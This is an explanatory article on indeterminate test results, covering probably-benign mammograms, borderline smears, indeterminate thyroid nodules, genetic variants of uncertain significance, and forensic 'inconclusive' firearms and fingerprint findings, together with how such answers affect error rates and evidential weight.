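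The researchers also excluded 108,811 women in the registry for insufficient follow-up. Of these, 64,417 had their mammograms too recently for full follow-up, which is not a concern, but the other 44,000 or so are roughly as many women as the study included. The 1.86% figure is too high for the category as a whole if women who notice a change are the most likely to return, but it could be too low if some of the missing women had their cancers diagnosed at other hospitals.

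The 2% limit holds only for patients like those in the original research. In preliminary results from the same database, the cancer rate in category 3 was as high as 15% among women with a history of breast cancer. AuntMinnie's *BI-RADS 3 means biopsy with prior breast cancer history* reports that 26.1% of these women had a biopsy. The same image can therefore be "probably benign" in one woman and suspicious in another, for the same reason that a test's predictive value changes with prevalence.

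*Follow-up Recommendations for Young, Average Risk Women With BI-RADS 3 Masses* (Shpanskaya, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examined women under 35 who had a smooth oval mass on ultrasound. Doctors biopsied 71 of the 228 masses, nearly always because the mass had grown, which is the standard trigger for a biopsy. All 71 were fibroadenomas, which are harmless lumps common at that age. The researchers suggest that one scan at six months, followed by ordinary check-ups, may be enough. The study found no cancers in 191 women, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. That is within the usual limit, though it doesn't establish a rate of zero. The study also left out most of the 662 women who had such masses, many of them presumably because they had too little follow-up.

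The category works less well for MRI. In *Follow-up results of BI-RADS 3 lesions on magnetic resonance imaging* (2024), radiologists in İzmir traced 216 lesions and found cancer in six, or 2.8%. They describe this as within the accepted range, although it is above 2%. Six cancers are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but pooled data from 2,183 lesions in earlier studies give a similar 2.3%, with individual studies ranging from 0.5% to 10.1%. Much of this variation probably comes from how lesions are assigned to the category. Mammography has a short list of qualifying findings, but on MRI the radiologist decides, as the meta-analysis *Breast lesions classified as probably benign (BI-RADS 3) on magnetic resonance imaging* notes. The patients also differ between studies, since some hospitals use MRI mainly for women at high risk.

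### Borderline cervical smears

Around 2001, more than 2 million American women a year were getting a borderline smear result (ASC-US). Doctors' usual options were to send all of these women for colposcopy or to repeat the smear and wait. *Comparison of Three Management Strategies for Patients With Atypical Squamous Cells* (Solomon, Schiffman and Tarone, 2001) reported the first results of the ALTS trial, which compared these options with a third, the HPV test.

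The researchers randomly assigned 3,488 women to one of the three. They followed all of them every six months for two years and gave everyone a colposcopy at the end. This is the great advantage over the breast registry, because even a woman whose first test was reassuring eventually had the definitive examination. By then doctors had diagnosed severe precancer in 8% to 9% of the women in every group, so the groups were comparable. *Results of a randomized trial on the management of cytology interpretations* gives the share of those cases that each strategy caught:

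| Strategy | Women sent for colposcopy | Severe precancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Colposcopy for everyone | 100% | 53.6% |
| HPV test | 55.6% | 72.3% |
| Repeat smears, colposcopy only if clearly abnormal | 12.3% | 54.6% |

The HPV test sent about half as many women for colposcopy as the first strategy, which examined all of them, yet it caught more of the disease. Colposcopists take tissue from whatever looks abnormal and can miss a small lesion. They may have looked harder at women they knew had the virus.

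The researchers recalculated the results to separate the choice of test from the skill of the examiner, counting a case as caught if the test would have sent the woman for colposcopy. By this measure, a single HPV test caught 92.4% of severe precancers. Repeat smears caught 95.4%, but only if the women came back twice and any borderline result led to colposcopy, which meant sending 67.1% of women for the examination. No woman in the trial developed invasive cancer, according to French in *HPV Triage for ASC-US Pap Results Makes Sense*, so the results concern precancer, not deaths.

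A later trial in Colombia tested the same three options in ordinary clinics. *Comparison of Hybribio-H13 and Hybrid Capture® 2 human papillomavirus tests* reports that the trial divided 2,661 women into three groups of about equal size, and that 80% of them attended the final visit after two years. The three strategies detected about equal numbers of moderate and severe precancers. But clinics using the HPV test missed about a third as many severe ones as clinics that sent everyone for colposcopy, although this figure is uncertain because there were few such cases. Only 88% of the women in the immediate colposcopy group had the procedure.

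Researchers in Norway compared an HPV test plus a smear with a smear alone, both done months after the first borderline result. *HPV DNA testing improves CIN2+ risk stratification and detection of CIN2+* reports that adding the HPV test found 39% more moderate or severe precancers in women with ASC-US. This follow-up study was not randomized, but its result is consistent with those of the two trials.

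### Thyroid nodules

Surgeons remove only some of the nodules with atypia of undetermined significance (AUS), so the cancer rate depends on which nodules a researcher counts. *Repeat Diagnoses of Bethesda Category III Thyroid Nodules* reports that Ho and colleagues found cancer in 37.8% of the AUS nodules that surgeons removed, but in 26.6% of all AUS nodules at the same center. The lower figure assumes that the nodules left in place were benign.

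*Prediction of malignancy risk in Bethesda III nodules* shows how many diagnoses can be missing after an indeterminate result. Pathologists at one hospital reported AUS for 754 nodules between 2020 and mid-2024. Surgeons removed 238 of them (31.6%), 55 had a second needle biopsy, and 52 had a genetic test. More than half had none of the three. Of the 276 nodules the researchers could analyze, 65.2% were cancers. Even if every other nodule was harmless, 24% of the 754 were cancers, close to the Bethesda system's average of 22%. The hospital's true rate could be anywhere above 24%, and statistical modelling can't determine it because the missing diagnoses were never made.

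A second needle biopsy is the cheapest next step, but its result is often indeterminate too. In *Repeat Diagnoses of Bethesda Category III Thyroid Nodules*, 27.6% of nodules came back as atypia of undetermined significance (AUS) again, and the share in earlier studies ranged from 19.0% to 48.6%. Nodules with two AUS results had a higher cancer rate than the rest, at 73.1%, though surgeons had no doubt chosen the more worrying ones to remove.

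Molecular tests can also split the group. They look for mutations or patterns of gene activity in cells from the needle sample. *Performance of a Multigene Genomic Classifier in Thyroid Nodules With Indeterminate Cytology* evaluated one of them, ThyroSeq v3, on 257 nodules with AUS or another indeterminate result. The test caught 94% of the cancers and cleared 82% of the benign nodules. It was negative for 61% of the nodules, and only 3% of those were cancers. A positive result is much less conclusive. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), told patients it meant about a 50% chance of cancer.

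Researchers know much less about how many operations the tests prevent than about how accurate they are. In a randomized trial at UCLA, about half the patients avoided diagnostic surgery. But every patient had a molecular test, because the trial compared ThyroSeq with a rival called Afirma. It found no significant difference between the two tests, but it could not show how many of these patients would have had surgery without a test.

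A negative test prevents an operation only if the patient would otherwise have had one. *Comparing the diagnostic accuracy of Afirma GSC to ThyroSeq V3* states that most patients with indeterminate nodules have surgery, but surgeons removed fewer than a third of the AUS nodules in the hospital records above. The European Thyroid Association (2023) cites a reduction of at most 13.4% in diagnostic surgery. Health Quality Ontario's assessment, *Molecular testing for thyroid nodules of indeterminate cytology*, rates the evidence that testing reduces operations as very low quality.

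*Molecular Testing and Surgical Outcomes in Bethesda III and IV Thyroid Nodules*, a retrospective study, reports a much bigger effect. The researchers judged treatment optimal for 67.5% of the 203 patients who had a molecular test and 25.1% of the 207 who did not. However, they did not assign patients to testing, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as which surgeon they saw or how worrying their nodules looked.

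Patients with a reassuring molecular result still need ultrasound scans. In *Outcomes of Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules Managed Nonoperatively after Molecular Testing* (2021), doctors watched 83 such nodules for a median of just over two years. Surgeons eventually removed ten. Four were cancers, and the scans had shown a change in all four. Some patients also have surgery for reasons other than possible cancer. In *Features of Cytologically Indeterminate Molecularly Benign Nodules Treated with Surgery*, Endo, Porter and colleagues studied 38 patients who had an operation despite a benign molecular result. The most common reason was that the nodule was pressing on the neck.

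### Uncertain genetic variants

Variants of uncertain significance (VUS) are common. Rehm and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million test results from 19 North American laboratories for a 2023 paper in *Genetics in Medicine*. Among multi-gene panel tests, 32.6% were inconclusive because of a VUS, and larger panels had higher rates. Testing a patient together with both parents reduced the rate.

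Mersch and colleagues published the largest study of what happens next in *JAMA* in 2018. It covered 1.45 million people whom one commercial laboratory had tested for hereditary cancer between 2006 and 2016. The laboratory had reclassified 7.7% of the 26,670 different variants of uncertain significance (VUS) it had found. Of those, 91.2% moved to benign or likely benign and 8.7% to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. About 25% of individual patients' VUS results eventually changed, a higher share because common variants collect evidence faster and affect more people. The median wait was 1.2 years for a downgrade and 1.9 years for an upgrade.

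The 91% covers only variants for which someone found enough evidence to classify them, so it is not the chance that a typical VUS is harmless. Evidence that a variant is harmless can be easier to get than evidence that it is harmful, for instance because the variant turns up in many healthy people. Still, the figure suggests that most patients who have irreversible surgery because of a VUS did not need it.

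Some patients probably do have surgery for that reason. For a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, Kurian and colleagues surveyed women in Georgia and Los Angeles who had recently had early breast cancer, 666 of whom reported a genetic test. Among women with a VUS, 51% of those at average risk of carrying a harmful mutation and 43% of those at higher risk had both breasts removed. Among women with a known harmful mutation, the figures were 85% and 80%. These figures don't prove that the VUS led to the surgery, because many women with cancer in one breast choose to have both removed whatever their test result. The surgeons' answers are more direct evidence. Half of those who treated few breast cancer patients, and 24% of those who treated many, said they managed a BRCA1 or BRCA2 VUS just as they would a harmful mutation.

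Officially, a result of "uncertain significance" should not guide treatment. But most reports give no probability for it, and it has no default next step, so a surgeon unfamiliar with the category has to come up with one. By contrast, a woman with a "probably benign" mammogram gets a follow-up appointment.

### Readers who use the middle category too often

Whether a patient gets an indeterminate result depends partly on who reads the test. According to an article in The Hospitalist, experts in ALTS reread 1,473 smears that good pathologists had called ASC-US and agreed on only 633 (43%). When the women in the trial had a new smear about two months later, only 32% got ASC-US again. Some of that change is real, because mild abnormalities often clear up by themselves, but the experts reread the same slides, so changes in the patients can't explain their disagreement.

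Rates for the other categories vary as much. On average, about 20% of thyroid samples are indeterminate, but the figure ranges from 10% to 38% between studies. For breast MRI, the share of scans in category 3 ranges from 1.2% to 24.3% between studies. Differences between patients account for part of this variation, but are unlikely to explain the full twentyfold range in breast MRI.

A high rate doesn't prove that doctors are using a category to avoid a decision, since nobody records that as the reason. Better evidence comes from giving doctors stricter criteria or better images and checking how cases are reclassified. When Chae and colleagues applied explicit criteria to ultrasound cases, nearly all of the cases they reclassified moved to benign. Better images had a similar effect on mammograms at a clinic studied by Raghu and colleagues, which introduced tomosynthesis, a technique that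 builds up a picture of the breast in thin layers. Over three years, the share of diagnostic mammograms in category 3 fell from 33.3% to 16.4%, while the share in the suspicious categories stayed the same. Apparently, much of what had been put in category 3 was normal tissue that the radiologists couldn't see well enough to dismiss.

Checking the cancer rate won't catch this kind of overuse. In *Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category*, Elezaby, Mao and colleagues analyzed just over 3 million diagnostic mammograms from the same national database that Berg and colleagues used. Radiologists had put 15.5% of them in category 3, and the cancer rate after two years was 0.91%, well below the 2% limit. But harmless findings lower this rate, as they do in thyroid samples, and each one brings another healthy woman back for repeat images. Because the limit only protects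 women from radiologists who are too relaxed about suspicious findings, a cap on how often radiologists use the category, like the one for AUS, would be needed to protect them from excessive caution.

The rate also varies within the category. Elezaby and colleagues found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high for calcium deposits as for other findings, and nearly four times as high in women over 70. Some women in the category could probably skip a visit, and others perhaps should have had a biopsy at the start.

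### Anxiety

Doctors often say that indeterminate results make patients anxious, but few good measurements exist. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Quality of Life Following Molecular Testing*, Schumm, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) gave 174 thyroid patients from the UCLA trial a questionnaire that scores anxiety from 0 to 100, with higher scores being worse. Patients with a benign molecular result averaged 24.8 at the start and 20.2 after more than a year, but the change was not statistically significant. Patients with a suspicious result averaged 33.9 at the start, and those who then had surgery improved.

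The researchers conclude that a benign molecular result reassures people for as long as the scans continue. That may be right, but the study had no group of patients whose nodules stayed indeterminate without a molecular test, and their anxiety is what one would most like to know about. Only 52 of the patients with a benign result answered the last questionnaire, compared with 102 at the start. The study does show one harm of a false alarm. Some patients had surgery after a suspicious molecular result and then learned that the nodule was benign. At the 4-to-12-month point, they were more depressed and more troubled by their appearance than the patients whose molecular result had been benign.

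In breast imaging, the best evidence is what women do. *Outcome of Imaging and Biopsy of BI-RADS Category 3 Lesions* (Polat, Merchant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 2,319 category 3 findings at one center. Doctors biopsied 173 of them, more than half immediately, and in 64.5% of cases they did so because the patient or her doctor wanted a biopsy, not because anything had changed. Only five of the 783 findings with a known outcome were cancers. Statistically, a 2% chance of cancer is a good reason to wait, but many people evidently don't want to live with it for two years.

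### Missed visits

Others don't come back at all. Of the findings that Polat and colleagues expected to follow, only 16.7% were checked at all three visits and 30.6% at none. In the Berg study, just 6% of women completed every recommended visit, partly because radiologists had released many of them early. Attendance was better at Chung and colleagues' clinic, where 83.3% of women returned at six months, 75.9% at 12 months and 53.9% at 24. One of the six cancers in the İzmir MRI study was in a woman whose follow-up stopped during the Covid pandemic. When she returned two years later, the lesion had grown considerably.

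All the cancers that Polat and colleagues found had appeared by the first follow-up, as had most of those in the Berg study. A clinic with limited staff would therefore do best to contact the women who miss the six-month visit.

Delay itself seems to make patients less likely to return for follow-up. *Incomplete follow-up of positive HPV tests*, an overview of randomized screening trials, found that around 90% of women had the recommended follow-up when their screening result sent them straight to colposcopy. The share was considerably lower when the plan was to repeat the test 6 to 18 months later. This comparison only suggests that delay was the cause, because the trials took place in different countries, from Canada to India, and none randomly assigned women to a short or a long wait to compare attendance. But it is consistent with the falling attendance in breast surveillance.

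Running the HPV test on the original sample removes the second appointment. *Identifying women with cervical neoplasia using human papillomavirus DNA testing* used this approach and estimated that sending HPV-positive women for colposcopy and repeating the smear for everyone else would find 96.9% of the high-grade lesions. Similarly, the UCLA doctors took an extra sample at the first biopsy of a thyroid nodule and automatically sent it for molecular testing if the pathologist couldn't decide. The patient had one biopsy appointment, and by the time she heard that her cells were indeterminate, there was often a molecular result to clarify what that meant for her.

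Follow-up of a VUS has none of these advantages. The next test has no date, and the answer comes whenever a laboratory gathers enough evidence. The laboratory must then reach the doctor who ordered the test, perhaps two years earlier, and the doctor must find the patient.

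## What does "inconclusive" tell a court?

Unlike most patients with an indeterminate result, a defendant often can't have another test, because the marks on a spent cartridge case won't become clearer with time. Studies suggest that an "inconclusive" report from a firearms examiner is usually evidence in the defendant's favor. When researchers knew which gun had fired each cartridge, they found that examiners gave inconclusive results much more often when the guns were different. Jurors who aren't told this may well assume that the examination produced no useful information.

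### Comparing cartridge cases

A cartridge case is the metal tube that holds the powder and the bullet. When a pistol fires, the firing pin strikes the case and the explosion presses the case against the steel behind it, and both leave marks. Suppose the police find a case at a crime scene and later seize a suspect's pistol. The examiner fires the pistol to produce sample cases, then checks class characteristics, such as caliber, which all guns of a model share. If those match, the examiner uses a microscope to compare individual characteristics, the tiny imperfections that manufacture and wear leave on a particular gun.

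Many US examiners report the result on a scale from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners. AFTE (1992) defines six conclusions:

| Conclusion | What the examiner found |
|---|---|
| Identification | Class characteristics agree, and individual ones agree more than marks from different guns can |
| Inconclusive, some agreement | Class characteristics agree, and individual ones agree somewhat, but not enough to identify |
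| Inconclusive, neither | Class characteristics agree, but individual ones are missing, too few or not reproducible |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | Class characteristics agree, and individual ones disagree, but not enough to eliminate |
| Elimination | Class or individual characteristics disagree significantly |
| Unsuitable | The item is not fit for examination |

"Unsuitable" resembles the contaminated urine culture, because no valid examination took place. The three inconclusive grades are indeterminate findings, each with a reason and a rule for when it applies. However, the rules depend on what counts as "insufficient", which the scale doesn't quantify. The scale also includes no risk range or next step.

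Many laboratories don't use the grades. According to the Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), 63% of the 49 examiners in a study of bullet comparisons normally work with a single inconclusive category. OSAC (2020), a US body that drafts forensic standards, noted that laboratories report inconclusive comparisons in different ways.

### A test of 228 examiners

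*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) tested 228 examiners from crime laboratories across the US. The cartridge cases came from 28 pistols that had been in ordinary circulation, 14 Beretta 92FS and 14 HiPoint C9. Each examiner received eight sets of cases by mail, four for each model. Each set contained three cases from one gun and a fourth to compare with them. The fourth came from the same gun about half the time.

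In most earlier studies, every case had a match somewhere in the package, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest one. Here a case might have no match, as in real work. The examiners made 1,811 comparisons:

| Conclusion | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 59 | 323 |
| Elimination | 1 | 572 |
| All | 911 | 900 |

Only six of the 1,429 definite answers were wrong, but 382 comparisons (21.1%) were inconclusive. The inconclusive rate was 6.5% for same-gun pairs and 35.9% for different-gun pairs.

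Specificity, the share of different-gun pairs that examiners eliminated, was 99.1% when inconclusive results were left out and 63.5% when they were counted in the total. So if an innocent person owned the same model of gun used in a crime, there was more than a one-in-three chance that the examiner would not clear them. Counting inconclusive results lowered sensitivity much less, from 99.9% to 93.4%. Guyll and colleagues treat an inconclusive result as neither right nor wrong, which some other researchers dispute.

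Overall, an inconclusive result had a likelihood ratio of about 0.18. A juror who saw a 50% chance that the suspect's gun was the one used should lower it to about 15%. The ratio was 0.31 for Berettas and only 0.02 for HiPoints. HiPoints leave many parallel lines on the cartridge case, which makes a match easy to confirm. Examiners identified all but three of the 457 same-gun HiPoint pairs, so 145 of the 148 inconclusive results for HiPoints came from different guns.

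### Grades that point in opposite directions

The examiners in this study used the three inconclusive grades, but Guyll and colleagues merged them for their analysis. They published the counts for each grade, and the separate likelihood ratios below are new calculations from those counts, not results from the paper. The ratios cover the Berettas, with 454 same-gun pairs and 451 different-gun pairs.

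| Inconclusive grade | Same gun | Different guns | Likelihood ratio | Chance of same gun, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some agreement | 36 (7.9%) | 11 (2.4%) | 3.3 | 76% |
| Neither | 18 (4.0%) | 69 (15.3%) | 0.26 | 21% |
| Some disagreement | 1 (0.2%) | 92 (20.4%) | 0.01 | 1% |
| No grade given | 1 | 6 | | |
| All inconclusive | 56 (12.3%) | 178 (39.5%) | 0.31 | 24% |

"Some agreement" was evidence that the same gun fired both cartridge cases, although the pooled inconclusive category was evidence that different guns did. Two defendants who own Berettas could therefore both get the result "inconclusive" even if the examiner's observations tripled the odds that one defendant's gun was used and nearly ruled out the other's.

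The ratio of 0.01 is based on a single same-gun case. Three more such cases would have raised it to about 0.04. The grade is clearly evidence that the guns were different, but the study can't establish how strong that evidence is.

The HiPoint counts suggest that "some agreement" does not always favor a match. Examiners chose that grade for two same-gun pairs and 16 different-gun pairs, a ratio of 0.12. Two cases are again very few, but the direction makes sense, because if nearly every true match is obvious, partial agreement is a sign that the guns differ.

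Two other studies have counts for the same grades. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons, with guns and ammunition chosen to make the work difficult. Busey (2022), in *Validating Conclusion Scales in the Forensic Sciences*, had 20 toolmark examiners compare scrape marks from screwdrivers and chisels. The same calculation gives these likelihood ratios:

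| Comparisons | Some agreement | Neither | Some disagreement | All inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beretta cartridge cases, Guyll and colleagues | 3.3 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| HiPoint cartridge cases, Guyll and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Cartridge cases, Monson and colleagues | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Bullets, Monson and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Tool marks, Busey | 1.8 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

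The grades are in the same order in every row, so examiners' choices between them clearly reflect real differences in the evidence. But the strength of each grade varies a lot between rows. "Some agreement" is mild evidence of a match in most of the cartridge-case rows and no evidence either way for bullets. The middle grade should be close to 1, since by definition the examiner saw neither agreement nor disagreement, yet it is evidence for different sources in all five rows.

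Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, argue that an inconclusive observation is one with a likelihood ratio near 1. By that standard, many of the results that examiners call inconclusive are not. They also find that the language used for identifications is too strong. In the data from Monson and colleagues, an identification had a likelihood ratio of a little under 100, but a draft standard equates identification with "extremely strong support", which would imply a ratio above a million on a scale that DNA analysts use.

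Aggadi and colleagues propose that examiners report a number. An examiner would see about six benchmark pairs, arranged by how strongly they support a match, and place the new pair among them. Researchers would already know the benchmarks' likelihood ratios, so software could estimate one for the new pair. The estimate would still depend on the examiner's judgment, but it would replace "insufficient" with a comparison that someone else could check.

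### Why examiners avoid eliminations

The imbalance may arise because agreement is easier to see than disagreement, or because examiners apply different standards to the two. If every gun's marks are unique, as the profession assumes, enough agreement proves that one gun fired both cartridge cases. But marks from the same gun can also differ because of dirt, wear, different ammunition or deliberate alteration. AFTE's procedures manual, which the Bullet Black Box Working Group quotes, calls elimination on individual characteristics "an exceptional situation".

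Some laboratories forbid such eliminations altogether, as was the case for 7% of the examiners in the study by Monson and colleagues. But policy is only part of the explanation, because 18 of the 49 examiners in the bullet study never excluded a gun of the same model even though their agencies allowed it. Training and local custom probably matter too. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2021) found stark differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different norms. *Blind testing in firearms* found the same imbalance in Houston, where examiners took the test cases for real ones, so it isn't just a result of examiners knowing that they are in a study.

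In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 18% of examiners never made an elimination. They identified every same-gun pair and called every different-gun pair inconclusive, so their "inconclusive" was equivalent to an elimination. Their use of the "some disagreement" grade is also misleading, because its definition implies that they would have eliminated the pair if they had seen more disagreement.

That 18% was about 41 people, each with about four different-gun pairs, so they probably produced about half of the 323 inconclusive results for different guns. Without them, the likelihood ratio for an inconclusive result would be roughly 0.37 instead of 0.18. That is weaker evidence, but it still favors different guns, so examiners who never eliminate account for only some of the imbalance.

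A defense lawyer faced with an inconclusive result should therefore ask how often the examiner eliminates a gun, and on what grounds. Lund and Iyer (2024) argue more generally for such questions in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*. They point out that the likelihood ratio a juror uses is the juror's own, and should depend on how the expert performed in tests with known answers. The same opinion deserves less weight from an expert who made several errors in a few tests than from one who made none in many. Telling the court only that the method "has been validated" omits these results.

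### What the defense should receive

Guyll and colleagues recommend that prosecutors disclose inconclusive results to the defense, and that defense lawyers consider them as possible grounds for reopening a conviction. They worry that lay people will assume such a result is worthless and miss its value to an innocent defendant.

The recommendation would be more useful if it also covered the grade. With only the word "inconclusive", a lawyer can't tell whether the examiner saw some disagreement, which could help the defense a lot, or some agreement, which could hurt it. If the laboratory doesn't use grades, the examiner's notes may be the only place to find this out.

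The numbers from these studies don't transfer directly to a courtroom. A badly damaged cartridge case or bullet may give an inconclusive result whichever gun fired it, and the likelihood ratio would then be closer to 1. The Bullet Black Box Working Group reports that damaged bullets produced more inconclusive results, and warns against applying rates from one combination of gun and ammunition to another. The studies also compared guns that are hard to tell apart, whereas an examiner will nearly always eliminate a suspect's gun if it has the wrong caliber. An expert could reasonably tell a jury that inconclusive results are more common when the guns differ, but to quote 0.31, the expert would need evidence from similar guns and cartridge cases in similar condition.

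### Longer scales for fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners traditionally have fewer options. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, a 2020 study, lists identification, exclusion, inconclusive and "no value", which is for prints too poor to compare. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a draft standard that adds support for the same source and support for different sources, one on each side of "inconclusive".

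Carter and colleagues tested a scale of this kind in 2020. They had 27 examiners make 60 comparisons each, using a scale of either three or five conclusions. Examiners made fewer identifications with the longer scale. Busey, who worked on that study, repeated it with 32 other examiners. Each examiner used each scale for 30 comparisons and learned which one applied before comparing the prints. Half of the pairs came from the same finger. In the other half, the second print was a mirror image from the same person's opposite hand, chosen to make exclusion difficult.

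| Conclusion | Short scale, same finger | Short scale, different fingers | Long scale, same finger | Long scale, different fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 231 | 2 | 199 | 2 |
| Support for common source | | | 93 | 6 |
| Inconclusive | 220 | 207 | 131 | 154 |
| Support for different sources | | | 33 | 92 |
| Exclusion | 30 | 272 | 22 | 225 |

On the short scale, an inconclusive result had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so it was almost useless to a court as evidence. On the long scale, "support for common source" had a ratio of about 15, "inconclusive" 0.85 and "support for different sources" 0.36. These ratios, like the percentages below, are calculated from the counts in the table. They show that useful evidence in both directions was lost on the short scale. Some of the weaker identifications also moved into "support for common source", however, so its ratio of about 15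 doesn't come only from results that had been called inconclusive.

Examiners were more cautious with the longer scale. They identified 42% of the same-finger pairs, compared with 48% on the short scale, and excluded 47% of the different-finger pairs, compared with 57%. Coverage fell from 56% to 47%, while selective accuracy hardly changed, rising from 94% to 95%. Judged only by its definite answers, the longer scale was therefore worse overall.

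The long scale looks better if "support" answers count as correct when they point in the right direction. By that measure, examiners were correct in 64% of comparisons on the long scale and 52% on the short one. They also pointed in the wrong direction more often on the long scale, in 7% of comparisons compared with 3%. The long scale is probably worthwhile if detectives treat a "support" answer as a lead to investigate, but a jury that treats it as an identification could convict an innocent person.

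Busey analyzed the change with a model that separates examiners' skill from their threshold, the amount of evidence for a match above which they report an identification. He assumed that skill was the same on both scales and found that a higher threshold on the longer scale fitted the results. "Identification" therefore meant something slightly different on each scale, despite having the same written definition. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, shows that such small shifts can greatly change error rates and the weight of the evidence, so a laboratory that adopts a longer scale can't assume that its old error rates still apply.

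The wording of the categories matters as well as their number. For another 34 fingerprint examiners, the top category on the long scale was "extremely strong support for common source" instead of "identification". They chose it for 180 same-finger pairs, compared with 250 identifications on the short scale. The toolmark examiners had five conclusions on both scales, and the same change of wording reduced their correct top-category answers from 178 to 136. Footwear examiners hardly changed their answers. But members of the public rated "identification" and "extremely strong support" as about equally strong, so they would probably not notice the extra caution.

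The fingerprint examiners had only written definitions of the new categories and no real training, so their thresholds might shift again with practice. Busey favors longer scales but warns that an identification can take much longer to reach than a "support" conclusion, so an examiner with a backlog may stop as soon as the weaker answer is justified. Busey recommends that each laboratory test a longer scale under its own working conditions before adopting it.

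## Should an indeterminate answer count as an error?

A single forensic study can produce an error rate below 1% or above 50%, depending on how researchers score inconclusive answers. In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) recalculated the rates for two US studies, a fingerprint study of 169 examiners by Ulery and colleagues (2011) and the bullet part of a study by Monson and colleagues. A false positive is an identification when the sources differ, and a false negative is an elimination when the source is the same.

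| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Fingerprints, false positives | Fingerprints, false negatives | Bullets, false positives | Bullets, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.2% | 14.2% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Counted as correct | 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Counted as wrong | 21% | 55% | 58% | 25% |

The bullet columns cover only examiners who eliminated at least one gun on its individual marks. The other examiners' only definite answers about different guns were a few wrong identifications, so their false positive rate is 100% if inconclusive answers are left out and 0.4% if they count as correct.

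The choice matters in court because the US Supreme Court, in *Daubert* (1993), listed error rates among the factors judges can use to decide whether a jury should hear scientific evidence. A lawyer who wants firearms evidence admitted can quote an error rate of 0.8%, while an opponent can quote 58% from the same study by counting indeterminate answers as errors.

### Correct, wrong or left out

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, review eight papers on the question and note that researchers have proposed nearly every possible answer. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president suggested leaving inconclusive answers out of the error rate. This has some appeal for a court that has heard an identification, because the rate then shows how often definite answers are wrong. But an examiner can lower this rate just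 by declining more of the hard comparisons, as an AI model can when its selective accuracy is reported without its coverage.

Both studies in the table originally counted inconclusive answers as correct by including them in the total but not among the errors. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, also accepts an inconclusive result as satisfactory when the marks don't support a definite one. In *Blind testing in firearms*, its staff compare such results to the detection limit of a toxicology test, below which the instrument can't measure a drug. The comparison is fair for a crushed bullet, but a toxicologist can measure an instrument's detection limit, whereas firearms examiners largely decide for themselves where the limit is.

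Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, finds it absurd to count these answers as correct. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, she said she would not accept "inconclusive" from a student in an exam. But a good student can normally find the answer to an exam question, while even a good examiner may not be able to find one from a damaged bullet. Scoring an inconclusive answer the same as a wrong one also rewards guessing, as most AI benchmarks do. Cuellar thinks nobody knows the true error rates, and she does not claim that the high figures are the true ones.

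### Was the evidence good enough?

Dror and Scurich proposed a compromise in 2020. An inconclusive answer would count as correct if the evidence was too poor for a decision and as an error if it was good enough. A panel of independent experts, or the most common answer in the study, would determine which comparisons were too poor. The proposal addresses a real fault, answering "inconclusive" when the evidence is good enough for a decision, which Dror and Langenburg had described a year earlier as taking the "easy way out".

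Whether one gun fired two bullets is a fact, even when it is hard to judge, but whether the marks are sufficient is an opinion. Weller and Morris objected that the proposal presents agreement between examiners as accuracy. Biedermann and Kotsoglou argued that it invents a third possible truth, as if two bullets could come from the same gun, different guns or neither. Biedermann returns to this point in *'Inconclusives'*, a 2026 commentary, arguing that "inconclusive" describes what an examiner reported, not the bullet.

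Examiners also agree too little for their consensus to make a good answer key. In the study by Monson and colleagues, two examiners working independently reached the same conclusion in 62% of 2,778 bullet comparisons, according to counts in the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint*. About two thirds of all answers on bullets fired from different guns were inconclusive or "unsuitable", so a majority vote would often make "inconclusive" the right answer and mark an examiner wrong for correctly eliminating the gun.

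Dorfman and Valliant wanted objective measurements to decide which inconclusive answers are errors. Until those exist, they would treat all of them as potential errors and rely on blind testing. Arkes and Koehler, by contrast, saw an inconclusive answer as a statement that the available evidence is insufficient. They considered it neither correct nor incorrect because there is no ground truth to compare it with.

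Arkes and Koehler's position is logically the most convincing of these, because an examiner who gives an indeterminate answer makes no claim about the source. But under this position, an examiner who never makes a claim will never make an error, so anyone who adopts it needs another way to detect excessive caution.

### Making examiners choose

Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, would remove the inconclusive option. He uses signal detection theory, which separates an examiner's skill from the amount of evidence the examiner requires, as Busey's model of fingerprint examiners does. Allowing "inconclusive" gives the examiner two cut-offs instead of one, with the inconclusive category between them.

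Other people don't know where an examiner sets these cut-offs, which can differ between examiners or change over time. Moving them apart lowers the error rate without any improvement in skill. In Albright's model, the average error rate more than doubles when the middle cases are included. He calls it circular to base low error rates only on definite answers, since examiners do well on the comparisons they find easier.

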